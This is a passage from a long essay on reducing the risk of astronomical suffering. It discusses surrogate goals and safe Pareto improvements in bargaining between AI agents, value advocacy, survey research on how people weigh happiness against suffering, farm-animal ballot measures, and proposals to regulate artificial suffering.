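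A division of labour requires each side to know what the other is doing and to avoid damaging it. Free riding is easy to mistake for this. The two donors in the earlier example each wanted to leave the shared research to the other, and if both did so, nobody would fund it. A suffering reducer who leaves pandemic prevention to others meets the requirement by studying threats between AI systems, but would violate it by campaigning against their hopes for space.

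### How a surrogate goal deflects a threat

Research on threats is a good example of narrow work that others have little reason to oppose. Its central idea is the surrogate goal, a harmless target for threats, such as the worthless file in the earlier example. Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann coined the name in 2017.

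Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give an example from business. Bob lets an AI agent make some of his decisions. His rival Alice announces that unless he leaves the local market, she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking him. But Bob has already made his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements, so she can threaten to burn the money instead.

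Some invented figures show who gains. Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $300 and earn Alice $300, that the advertisements would do Bob $1,000 of damage, and that his agent gives in to 60% of such threats. On average, they can expect these results:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice threatens to run advertisements** | 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 100 = $140 | −0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 1,000 = −$580 |
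| **Alice threatens to burn money** | 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 100 = $140 | −0.6 × 300 = −$180 |

Bob is $400 better off and Alice loses nothing. He still has to leave the market just as often, but he no longer suffers any damage when Alice carries out a threat, which is what matters most to suffering reducers.

With these figures, Alice has no reason to prefer one threat to the other. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* suggests making the harmless threat slightly more attractive. If threatening to burn $99 worked as well as threatening to spend $100 on advertisements, Alice would save a dollar each time she had to carry out the threat.

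The agent's responses to the two threats have to match closely. Alice would expect $100 from threatening to burn $100 if the agent gave in half the time, and $220 if it gave in 80% of the time, compared with $140 from threatening to run the advertisements.

### What makes surrogate goals hard to build

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines an agent that desperately wants to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres practically never occur by chance, so the goal wouldn't distract the agent from its ordinary work. But a threatener who wanted to apply more pressure could threaten to kill someone as well as make the sphere. The agent might therefore do better to mind larger spheres more, so that a threatener could raise the stakes by using more platinum instead.

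Circumstances can also change. If platinum became cheap, threats to make spheres would become cheap too, and the agent would face more of them. A surrogate goal also has to work for groups. A threat to kill Alice puts pressure on her whole family. If each relative has a different surrogate goal, no single harmless threat would put pressure on all of them, so the threatener might still prefer to threaten Alice's life.

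In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds the problem of private information. Suppose a friendly newspaper will sell Alice the advertisements for $80, and Bob doesn't know this. Threatening to run them is now worth 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 80 = $148 to her, so she prefers it to threatening to burn $100. To make burning money equally attractive, Bob's agent would have to give in to 62% of those threats instead of 60%, which would raise his expected loss from $180 to $186. That is a small price for avoiding an expected loss of $580. But Bob has to guess how large a concession he needs, and other threateners can take advantage of it too. Baumann's *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models this problem mathematically, with a threatener who knows more than the target about how much the threatener would lose by carrying out a threat, for example in reputation.

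Surrogate goals must also be credible. People usually infer what someone cares about from how they behave. An agent that never acts to prevent platinum spheres gives no sign of minding them, but acting to prevent them wastes resources. Baumann hopes AI systems could escape this dilemma if designers made the systems' goals open to inspection.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A safe one does this no matter how the parties would have bargained without it, so they don't need to agree on what is fair or who would have won. This removes an obstacle in Fearon's example, where two people who are both certain of victory can't agree on how to divide $100.

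*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates the idea with a version of the game of Chicken. Two players each choose to dare or swerve. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would normally never concede, because swerving always gives them a higher payoff. But the two payoffs total 8 if player 2 concedes and at most 6 otherwise, so the players can use conceding to create a surplus and share it.

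Before the game, they agree that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. They then carry out whatever actions and payments they have agreed on for that pair of answers. If player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", for example, player 2 concedes and player 1 pays back 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. The table shows the payoffs before and after the agreement, with player 1's first:

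| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | −9, −9 becomes −2, −2 | 5, 1 becomes 5, 3 |
| **Player 1 swerves** | 1, 5 becomes 3, 5 | 3, 3 becomes 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Because the same formula applies to every payoff, each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players will make the same choices as before. Whatever they choose, neither player does worse than without the agreement. Even two players who are each sure that the other will swerve can sign it, and if both are wrong, each loses 2 instead of 9.

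Another method is to renegotiate after bargaining fails. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies this for agents that bargain through computer programs. In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. With renegotiation, each system makes the same demand, but if they fail to agree, they fight for control without the doomsday device. The fight might still be terrible, but they avoid the worst outcome without either side lowering its demands.

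### Why agents might turn down a safe improvement

An agreement that would make everyone better off can still fail. Someone who would have demanded 50% might demand 60% once conflict is less dangerous, much as an insured driver may take more risks. DiGiovanni therefore expects each side to seek assurance that its agreement won't lead the other to demand more. Researchers haven't settled what that assurance should be. It might be enough for an agent to make the same demand whether or not the other side takes part. A stricter condition is that the agent demands what it would have demanded had it known from the start that the other side would refuse.

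The parties may also prefer different safe improvements, which creates a new bargaining problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 random games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Allowing payments between the players made safe improvements much more common but tended to make it harder to agree on one, because the players could argue about who should pay whom. They also proved that if an outsider is willing to bet on how the game will turn out, a safe improvement exists in nearly every game where the players' interests aren't directly opposed.

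*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) is about how to infer that a change is a safe improvement without first predicting which equilibrium the players will settle on. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player would want to change only their own choice, and a game like Chicken has several.

Advanced AI systems could work out safe improvements for themselves, and DiGiovanni agrees that they will probably use them by default. The reason to work on this now is that people or early AI systems might rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. An exception written in advance might avoid this with little added risk. In the terms of the model, the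 work is valuable only if it prevents mistakes of this kind, so its relevance could be much lower than the size of the disaster suggests.

### First experiments with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals in language models. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory and threatens either to spread damaging rumors about the restaurant or to burn some of the company's own money. The researchers wanted models to give in to the two threats equally often.

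Explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked poorly. A three-step method worked much better. The model first checks whether it has received a threat to burn money, then translates it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally responds to the translation. Each step takes place in a separate conversation, so the one that produces the response contains no indication that the original threat was harmless. Further training on examples was slightly better at making responses to the two kinds of threat match.

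The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, models could prevent money from burning but nobody had made a threat, so a model with a well-designed surrogate goal should behave normally. Behavior changed by at most about 1–5% with the three-step method, depending on the model, and by about 9% after further training. It changed by a little over 5% with the simple prompt when models reasoned before answering, and by more than 10% when they didn't.

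These results show that a surrogate goal needn't make a model behave strangely in other situations, but they come from models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now far out of date. The models were also limited to giving in or refusing. In a real dispute, Bob might respond to hostile advertisements with some of his own, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The experiments are only proxy evidence about s-risks, because no other agent stood to gain from getting around the surrogate goal, as a powerful adversary would.

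DiGiovanni now plans to test whether AI models make commitments that would rule out safe improvements and to offer the results to safety teams at AI companies. The 2026 agenda describes current models as mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, though useful for some tasks. It also includes preparing to hand over more of the research to AI as models improve.

### A narrow aim without a victim

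Most of the people who developed the idea of surrogate goals wanted to prevent the worst suffering. Their aim was narrow, but in the example Alice loses nothing and Bob gains a lot. People who want a large and flourishing future could also gain, since a hostile AI system might threaten human survival instead of torture. Lobbying against space settlement can have the same narrow aim, but if it succeeded, many other people would lose what they most want. So the reason for choosing a project doesn't determine how much it harms other people's goals.

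How much a safeguard harms others depends a great deal on its design. Instead of giving his agent a surrogate goal, Bob could commit it never to give in to threats. That might protect his business better, but it would take away Alice's expected $140, so she would have a reason to punish him. Baumann points out that she would target something Bob really cares about, because only that could deter him from making the commitment. A surrogate goal leaves the threatener no worse off, so even someone who cares only about preventing suffering has a reason to try it first.

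## Changing people's values: arguments, experiments and votes

A surrogate goal works without changing anyone's mind about ethics. Suffering reducers can also try to change what people value, hoping that whoever shapes the future will care enough about suffering to prevent it. These efforts can be narrow or cooperative, depending on which values they promote and how.

### Suffering-focused ethics or a wider moral circle

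In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* (2017), Baumann lists several ideas that advocates could spread. They could promote suffering-focused ethics directly, by answering common objections and writing thought experiments in its favor. They could work on moral circle expansion, which means getting people to take the interests of more beings into account, such as farmed animals, wild animals and digital minds. They could also try to convince people that s-risks are likely enough to deserve attention. This is partly a matter of evidence, since someone may already hate torture but think it will never happen on an astronomical scale.

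Promoting suffering-focused ethics is the narrower approach because it means persuading people to change how they weigh suffering against happiness, and those who are persuaded may stop supporting a large, flourishing future. Moral circle expansion is more cooperative because classical utilitarians, believers in animal rights and strict negative utilitarians can all want people to take digital minds seriously.

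The Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how moral circles grow, tentatively argues for putting this work ahead of AI alignment. The basic case for both is similar. Humanity might last a very long time and spread to the stars, creating enormous numbers of sentient beings whose welfare depends heavily on people's values. But alignment alone wouldn't protect digital minds if an AI system's designers didn't care about them.

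Expanding the moral circle has more supporters than promoting suffering-focused views, but it protects less specifically against suffering. Suppose a company wants to create a billion digital workers who would be happy most of the time and in agony for the rest. Someone who has learned to care about digital minds might approve if they think the happiness outweighs the agony. Someone with a strongly suffering-focused view would object. One essay in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) argues that moral circle expansion might even increase future suffering.

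### Growing a small movement

The best-known argument for spreading values comes from Tomasik's *Values Spreading Is Often More Important than Extinction Risk* (2013). In it, a man called Bob wants to fill the universe with "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, but hardly anyone else does. Tomasik, who leans towards putting suffering first, uses Bob to illustrate a general point about unusual values.

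Let P be the probability that humans settle space, and let U/N be the share of influence over the future held by people who agree with Bob. If every other future is worthless to Bob, his expected value is P × U/N. Raising P by 1% then does as much good as raising U by 1%, so he should work on whichever he can raise by the larger percentage. Tomasik guesses that an organisation with a budget of several million dollars would be lucky to change the odds of survival by 0.1%, but might increase the number of utilitronium supporters by 1%, 5% or 10% with the same money.

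This advantage depends on the movement being small. Adding 500 people to a movement of 5,000 increases its size by 10%, while adding 50,000 to a movement of 50 million increases it by only 0.1%.

The argument also depends on how much Bob values ordinary futures. Tomasik extends the formula by giving them a value E, where utilitronium is worth 1, so Bob's expected value is roughly P × (U/N + E). If Bob's supporters have a hundred-thousandth of the influence and E is one ten-thousandth, increasing their number by 10% is about nine times as good as improving the odds of survival by 0.1%. But if E is one hundredth, improving the odds of survival is about ten times as good as adding those supporters. On these figures, only someone who considers nearly all likely futures close to worthless should accept Tomasik's conclusion.

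Forethought's *Better Futures* makes a related argument that doesn't require such unusual values. Suppose humanity has a 99% chance of survival, but its expected future if it survives is only 1% as good as it could be. The expected loss from the poor quality of the future is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. The loss from the risk of not surviving is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, which is almost 10,000 times smaller. This comparison leaves out how hard each problem is to solve, and changing the values of a whole civilisation could be extremely hard.

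Bob's calculation doesn't apply directly to suffering reducers, because many of them doubt that raising P is good. They can still use the point about small movements, and Baumann gives them a reason to think that even a minority could achieve a lot. Society cares little about farmed animals, yet it has basic welfare laws and often requires slaughterhouses to stun animals, and these measures prevent a large part of the suffering that would otherwise occur. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of suffering a society prevents is the square root of the share of influence held by people who care about it. Raising their influence from 1% to 4% would then raise prevention from 10% to 20%, while raising it from 81% to 84% would raise prevention only from 90% to about 92%.

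This argument is strongest for incidental suffering and much weaker for suffering inflicted by a sadistic ruler. If mild concern achieves so much, ordinary compassion may be enough to prevent the most easily avoided suffering, even if nobody adopts suffering-focused ethics. Baumann adds that the concern must be consistent. Most people care about dogs and cats but do nothing for farmed animals, so mild concern may never extend to digital minds unless somebody works to extend it.

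### When persuasion is a contest

Some people hope to change long-term values so that society will eventually use its resources differently. The main objection came from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who argued in *Against moral advocacy* (2013) that such a change was far-fetched and wouldn't be particularly desirable even if it were possible. As Baumann summarises the argument, spreading values is often a zero-sum game, in which one side can gain only what another loses. If one group campaigns for its values, other groups will campaign for theirs, and their efforts cancel out, as would the gifts of the two donors in Ord's example who planned to give to opposite sides of the gun debate.

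How far this is true depends on where the converts come from. Suppose a society has 100,000 people with equal influence. Two movements have 5,000 members each, and the other 90,000 people care about neither cause. If each movement recruits 1,000 of these people, its share of the influence rises from 5% to 6%. Both movements gain influence relative to the people who care about neither cause, but not relative to each other. If the movements instead had 50,000 members each, they could recruit only from one another, and two equally successful campaigns would leave each with 50% of the influence.

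Baumann thinks the world is closer to the first situation. Many people disagree with effective altruism or with concern for animals, but few see these ideas as a serious harm to their own values, and hardly anyone campaigns for the exact opposite. Nobody wants to minimise total welfare, for example. This reply works better for moral circle expansion than for suffering-focused ethics, because the people most likely to take up suffering-focused ethics already think carefully about the long-term future, and many of them would otherwise work to make it large and happy. Baumann concedes that pure promotion of one's own values can be a cooperation problem, but notes that defecting is sometimes rational.

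Tomasik later found the objection more persuasive and added a note to his essay saying that he now disagrees with the essay insofar as it encourages defection in prisoner's dilemmas with many players. He made an exception for logical arguments and thought experiments that help people discover what they really care about. He thinks people should welcome these, but that purely self-promotional campaigns waste resources that could go to projects that benefit everyone.

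The exception makes sense because an argument can also change the mind of the person who offers it. However carefully someone has thought about ethics, other people have thought just as carefully and disagree. A suffering reducer who presents the two-planets thought experiment together with Hurka's toothache objection helps readers whichever view they end up with. Advertising, social pressure and appeals to loyalty, by contrast, work about equally well for good and bad ideas.

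It can be hard to separate reasoning from promotion, because someone has to choose which thought experiments to present and in what order. As Baumann acknowledges, people often hold the values they encountered first, or those of people they respect, even after reflection. An honest argument can therefore persuade people partly because they heard it early. A practical check is whether people with the opposite view would be willing to help write the material. A philosophy course designed by both sides would pass this check, unlike a recruitment campaign for suffering-focused ethics.

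### Whether changed values last

Persuading people now may have little effect on the distant future. Values might return to their old balance after a disturbance, as an ecosystem can, perhaps because advocacy provokes a reaction. Baumann mentions the Westboro Baptist Church, whose campaigns against gay people may have produced more activists for gay rights. Christiano has guessed that winning over another 10% of the world would, through its effect on later values, increase the value of the future by less than 1%.

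On another view, technology changes values and advocates contribute little. Industrial machinery, for example, may have done more than abolitionists to end slavery. Baumann replies that influence probably runs in both directions, since concern for animals also speeds up the development of cultured meat. Democracy, feminism and anti-racism all spread at least partly through advocacy. But these movements succeeded, and many others had little lasting effect.

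Baumann also argues that advocacy might matter even if society later returns to its old values, because people who join a movement now can work on the technologies and institutions of the next few decades. Tomasik points out that a powerful AI system or a set of distant colonies could preserve their founders' values indefinitely. If something like this is likely to happen soon, the values of a few people at AI companies may matter much more than those of the general public. Baumann is mildly optimistic about advocacy but unsure whether it does more good than direct work on technology. He suggests combining the two by trying to influence the people who build the technology.

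People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are worth having. Forethought considers this weak evidence that people will eventually agree on the right values without deliberate efforts to change them. Almost any plan is easier for someone who is healthy and rich, so people can agree on these goods while disagreeing about what to do with them. Agreement about health is also a poor guide to whether people would accept some torture in exchange for a much larger civilisation.

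### How people weigh happiness against suffering

If many people already put suffering first, advocates have less persuading to do. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) describes nine experiments with 5,776 participants. Althaus was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, but the team preregistered several of the experiments and published the data.

In the first experiment, 474 Americans provided usable answers. Some imagined a world of 1,000 people who were each either extremely happy, with feelings like falling in love, or extremely unhappy, with feelings like being tortured. The researchers asked what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that this world existed than that it didn't. The average answer was about 76%, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. Other participants considered single lives that mixed the same feelings, and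 on average they wanted people to be happy about 75% of the time.

Participants may simply have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love, so the next experiment, with 356 people, used a scale from −100 for the worst suffering imaginable to +100 for the greatest bliss. The average was 72% when both happiness and suffering were extreme and 65% when both were mild. In a third experiment, with 278 people, the researchers told participants that the happiness and suffering were mild and equally intense. The average fell to 62%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, giving the two equal or nearly equal weight.

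These answers imply the kind of exchange rate Althaus and Gloor use. An average of 76% corresponds to a rate of about 3, and 62% to about 1.6. Both rates are far below the ratio of happiness to suffering that many upside-focused people expect. On this evidence, the average participant gives suffering some extra weight but is much closer to a classical utilitarian than to a strict negative utilitarian.

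Other questions produce far higher rates. In a pilot study by the same team, 172 people considered pushing a button to create a new world, and on average wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. In an older pilot study, Rozin and Royzman asked 14 people whether they would cause one person a minute of intense pain to give other people a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All but one said no number of other people would be enough.

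This difference may have more to do with responsibility than with how people weigh suffering. Someone can believe a world is good overall and still refuse to cause the pain in it. Settling space or creating digital minds is more like pushing the button than judging a world that already exists, so the higher rates may be more relevant, but they come from much smaller samples.

### Adding people and enlarging civilisations

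Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people to imagine a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral, and then to add either one happy person (+100) or one unhappy person (−100). On a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, the average rating was 5.06 for adding the happy person and 3.08 for adding the unhappy one. The two judgements were about equally strong, although the researchers had expected the suffering to count for more. Many philosophers, by contrast, have thought that creating a miserable person is bad but creating a happy one is neutral, which would give suffering reducers a strong argument against enlarging the future.

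The economist Dean Spears reported a similar result in 2019. Participants considered a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% thought that the child's possible happiness and possible suffering were both morally relevant, while 15% thought that only the suffering was.

Stijn Bruers evaluated the work of Caviola and colleagues for the Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research, and had only weak confidence in the result on creating people. Bruers expects the answers to depend on which possible populations people can choose between, and thinks more people might treat happiness and suffering differently after reflection. A reader of *The psychology of population ethics*, a forum post about the research, noted that the participants' views seem inconsistent, because they gave suffering more weight when judging a whole population but thought it slightly good to add a person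 whose life was neutral.

The size of a population also changes people's judgements. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* discusses an experiment in which Caviola's team asked people to compare civilisations that would last for millions of years. On average, participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but preferred 1 billion to 10 billion. Their preference for a smaller unhappy population kept growing as the numbers rose. The Center concludes that democracies that followed their citizens' views would give higher priority to preventing huge miserable populations than to creating huge happy ones.

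This is the most encouraging survey result for suffering reducers, but it is hard to know how literally to take it. The median ideal size for the happy civilisation was 1.5 million people, less than a five-thousandth of today's population. Participants had read that there would be no overpopulation or shortage of resources, but some may have pictured crowding anyway. These comparisons did not include populations larger than 10 billion, so extending the result to astronomical numbers is a guess.

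Participants also tended to judge populations by their average happiness, which should worry suffering reducers. Some preferred to add new suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers would be slightly less miserable than the rest. If ten people are at −100, adding an eleventh at −90 raises the average to about −99 but increases total suffering from 1,000 to 1,090. The preference for the better total became stronger when the researchers encouraged people to reflect. This somewhat supports the view that thought experiments and arguments can help people as well as recruit them.

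Simpler polls suggest that concern about suffering is common. The Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technology, asked 14,866 people what a future civilisation should strive for, and about a third ranked minimising suffering highest. In Tomasik's survey of 99 people, about 45% said that no number of extra happy years would persuade them to accept one minute of extreme suffering. The institute's respondents were probably more interested in the long-term future than most people, and Tomasik's sample was too small to represent the public.

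The evidence of concern for animals is better. Espinosa and Treich (2025), in *Fairness Judgments About Animals*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,526 people in France. They found strong support for counting animal welfare directly in public decisions, and significant support for giving it at least as much consideration as human welfare. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reviews several studies and reports that most people believe there are moral limits on harming both animals and humans, but that humans matter more. A study of how these attitudes develop suggests that social influence could change the belief that humans matter more. That would be encouraging for moral circle expansion, though children who learn to value animals more may still grow up indifferent to digital minds.

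### Moral and practical arguments

Advocates also have to choose between arguments about cruelty, which may inspire supporters and anger opponents, and arguments about costs, which may do neither. Abeywickrama, Rhee and colleagues (2020) tested how moral arguments affect the people who make them in *Why Moral Advocacy Leads to Polarization and Proselytization*.

In three online experiments, the researchers asked participants to argue for their own opinion. Half had to use moral reasons, and the other half practical ones, such as economic consequences. The first experiment, with 255 Americans writing about immigration, confirmed that the instructions changed the language people used. In the second, 218 Australian students wrote about a policy that would limit home heating to 20°C in winter, and the researchers measured their opinions before and after. In the third, 115 Americans wrote about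 immigration and then said how likely they were to try to persuade others.

The results are weaker than the title suggests. In the second experiment, people who argued morally didn't become significantly more extreme in their opinions than people who argued practically (a difference of only about a fifth of a standard deviation, p = 0.16). The researchers did find an indirect link. People in the moral group used more language about loyalty, authority and purity, and those who used more of it tended to become more extreme. This link didn't appear in the third experiment, which may have been too small to detect it.

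The third experiment found a clearer effect on the wish to persuade others. People who had made moral arguments scored 0.4 standard deviations higher than those who had made practical ones (p = 0.03). Because there was no control group, we can't tell whether moral arguments increased this wish or practical arguments reduced it.

This is a mild warning for suffering reducers. People who spend years writing about torture in moral terms may become more eager to convert others, and perhaps less willing to bargain. But the experiments measured only single sessions, on topics far from s-risks, and did not study the people who read the arguments.

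In other research described by Abeywickrama and colleagues, moral arguments reduced Americans' support for torture more than cost-benefit arguments did. They were also better than economic arguments at getting company managers to act on employees' problems. But in another experiment, people who read morally framed messages said they would be more upset if those close to them disagreed. Moral arguments can therefore win support for a reform but also make it harder to compromise over it.

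The social scientists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer have studied a way around this, recasting an argument in terms of the audience's own values. In 2013 they reported that environmental messages about purity appealed more to conservatives than the usual messages about harm. In 2015 they found that conservatives were more favorable to same-sex marriage after reading that gay couples are proud and patriotic Americans than after reading an argument about fairness. Liberals responded better to arguments based on harm and fairness.

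Abeywickrama and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in arguments that people write themselves. They found no sign that political orientation changed how moral language affected people's opinions. This suggests that recasting works only in some situations, but it doesn't contradict Feinberg and Willer, because writing an argument is different from reading one from an opponent.

Suffering reducers could use the method without misleading anyone. They could tell a religious audience that creating beings in torment misuses power over life, and tell libertarians that it imprisons those beings without their consent. Both statements are compatible with a suffering-focused view. Nobody seems to have tested such messages about s-risks, so the evidence from marriage and the environment is only indirect.

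Recasting an argument wins people's support for a particular reform without changing their values. It is therefore part of the cooperative strategy of finding measures that people can accept for different reasons, and it has the same weakness, which is that those reasons may not lead people to oppose other kinds of suffering. For example, a libertarian who opposes creating unwilling digital prisoners may have no objection to digital minds that agree to suffer for pay.

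### Three votes on farm animals

People in surveys and experiments give opinions without having to pay for what they support. Votes on farm animals are closer to real decisions, because the winning side's choice becomes law and somebody has to pay for it. Like the possible victims of an s-risk, the animals can't vote or bargain. But no jurisdiction has voted on astronomical suffering, so these results are also only proxy evidence.

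| Vote | Main proposal | Official result |
|---|---|---|
| California, Proposition 12, 2018 | More space for hens, breeding pigs and veal calves | About 63% in favor |
| Switzerland, factory farming initiative, 2022 | Organic-level welfare standards for all farm animals | About 63% against |
| Denver, Ordinance 309, 2024 | A ban on slaughterhouses in the city | Nearly two-thirds against |

Supporters designed Proposition 12 to appeal to a wide audience. It set minimum amounts of space for farm animals and banned the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals that had less, including products from other states. People could vote for it without giving up meat. In the official voter guide, supporters also argued that it would reduce food poisoning and help family farmers. Some animal rights campaigners opposed it as too weak.

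The Swiss initiative would have written the dignity of farm animals into the constitution. Farms would have had up to 25 years to reach standards at least as strict as those of a leading organic label in 2018, and the rules would have covered imports. It would have changed much more than Proposition 12, though it fell far short of a ban on meat. The government and parliament recommended a no vote, and only the canton of Basel-Stadt voted yes.

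Denver's measure had the narrowest appeal. From 2026, it would have closed the city's only slaughterhouse, which processed lambs and employed about 160 people. The proposal required the city to give affected workers priority in its job programs, but opponents could still point to specific people who would lose their jobs. Residents could have kept eating lamb from elsewhere, so even voters who cared about the animals might have doubted that the ban would save any.

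The results give some support to a cooperative strategy, because the most broadly designed measure won and the narrowest one lost. But the Swiss initiative lost by nearly as much as Denver's ban, even though it was much more moderate, which suggests that breadth of appeal was not decisive.

Other differences could explain all three results. Supporters of Proposition 12 far outspent their opponents, while opponents of Denver's ban far outspent its supporters. California buys nearly all its pork from other states, so many of the farmers who had to change their barns couldn't vote, whereas Swiss farmers could and had the backing of a strong national association. Switzerland also already had some of the world's strictest animal welfare laws, so voters may have thought less needed fixing. Someone who voted for Proposition 12 in California might therefore have voted against the Swiss initiative.

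Comparing measures put to the same voters on the same day is more informative. Denver also voted on a ban on selling fur, which threatened fewer jobs and would have changed few people's daily habits. It lost too, but by a smaller margin. This fits the idea that people are more willing to protect animals when they have to give up less, though a single pair of votes is weak evidence.

The votes also don't show whether anyone's values changed. Californians had already approved a weaker law on animal confinement in 2008, with a similar majority. Proposition 12 went further without losing support, perhaps because the earlier law had changed what people considered normal, or because most voters had disliked cages all along. The Supreme Court upheld Proposition 12 in 2023 after a challenge from the pork industry, so the law can protect animals for years even if nobody's moral circle has grown.

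Reforms against s-risks would differ from all of these because campaigners couldn't show voters the victims, who don't exist yet and might be software, the way campaigners in California could show people a hen in a cage. But a rule against creating digital minds in agony wouldn't currently close any slaughterhouses or raise food prices. Farm animal campaigns suggest that such a rule would be easier to pass before an industry and its workers depend on what it bans.

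## Artificial suffering: one problem, two designs of reform

Reformers who want to prevent the creation of artificial minds in agony could seek a strict rule against building any machine that might be conscious, or a modest one that lets companies build such machines under supervision. Both designs address an incidental s-risk, in which useful AI systems turn out to suffer in enormous numbers.

Some experts think any system that carries out the right computations would be conscious, and others think consciousness depends on features of living bodies that computers lack. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, point out that the theories on both sides are somewhat speculative, so it is hard to be confident whether AI systems can be conscious, let alone have experiences that feel bad.

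### A moratorium until 2050

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global ban until 2050 on all research that directly aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He assumes that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness, so the proposal has a narrow aim.

Metzinger's argument starts from the principle that nobody should risk adding to the world's suffering without very good reasons. Conscious machines might one day far outnumber humans, and if they suffered, their makers might be unable to undo it. Nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or a theory of suffering that applies to computers as well as to brains, so nobody can calculate the risk. Metzinger considers it unethical to run an incalculable risk of this size.

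Much AI research could continue under the ban. A laboratory would have to stop if it was trying to build a conscious robot or realised that its experiments might produce consciousness as a side effect. But a company that created a conscious system without suspecting it would not have violated the ban.

The word "knowingly" also gives companies a reason not to investigate whether their models might be conscious. The ban would apply to a company whose scientists admitted the possibility, but not to a competitor that dismissed it. Legislators could close this gap by extending the ban to risks that a competent developer should have recognised.

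The ban might not last until 2050. Metzinger also wants society to pay for research on artificial suffering, and its results could lead to an early repeal, an extension or a more precise set of rules. He makes a start by listing four conditions that he thinks any suffering being must meet:

- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so it experiences the suffering as its own.
- It has states that it wants to end.
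- It experiences those states as simply real and can't recognise them as representations that its own mind has produced, so it can't distance itself from them.

If this is right, engineers could prevent suffering by blocking any one of the four. They might build a robot that registers damage and avoids more of it, but has no sense that the damage is happening to a self. Like cultured meat, such a robot would remove the conflict between people who want the product and people who object to the suffering. It might also be less efficient, because a system that tracks which of its states are only representations has more computing to do. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) raises doubts that a machine could keep pain's function of regulating behavior without any suffering.

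### Objections and reception

Butlin and Lappas reject the moratorium because companies may create conscious systems inadvertently as they pursue greater capabilities. For example, Perceiver's designers unintentionally gave the AI architecture some elements of a global workspace, a way of sharing information across a system that one prominent theory links to consciousness. If researchers stopped studying the subject, such accidents could still happen, and fewer people would be able to recognise them. Research could also identify conditions that consciousness requires, so that companies could build useful systems that don't meet them.

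The same knowledge could help an irresponsible company build a conscious system. Metzinger shares this worry and accepts that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might lead to the first case of it. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether people trying to prevent suffering would learn more from the research than people likely to cause it.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) makes a more basic objection, that the argument for a moratorium rests on a category error and is unsound as it stands. But the moratorium's premise is only that nobody can calculate the risk, so to defeat the case for caution, a critic would have to show that artificial suffering is impossible or extremely unlikely.

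No government appears to have adopted the proposal. From 2018 to 2020, Metzinger served on the expert group that wrote AI ethics guidelines for the European Commission. By his account, the group deliberately removed artificial suffering from the final documents, mainly because industry lobbyists saw any serious discussion of longer-term risks as a threat to their marketing. He says many of the more public-spirited members also didn't see why ethics should cover such uncertain risks. This is one participant's version, but it suggests a ban would face opposition from companies and indifference from many others.

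### Permission from an ethics committee

Tomasik imagines a robotics company that trains its robots with a very effective algorithm that also makes them suffer. Campaigners for robot welfare demand a ban. After a long fight in the legislature, the two sides agree that the company may use the algorithm only where it can show an ethics committee a clear need. The company keeps its most important uses of the algorithm, and far fewer robots suffer. The commercial pressure in this story is plausible, since Metzinger also expects suffering to become commercially attractive if it helps AI systems learn faster.

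To illustrate how such a compromise could work, suppose the company has 100 uses for the algorithm, which together earn it an extra $100 million, and the ten most valuable account for $60 million of this. If the committee approves only those ten, the company keeps 60% of the extra profit. If each use involves the same number of robots, suffering falls by 90%. But the most profitable uses may also involve the most robots. If those ten involve 80% of the robots, suffering falls by only 20%. A committee that considers only the company's need could therefore approve most of the harm.

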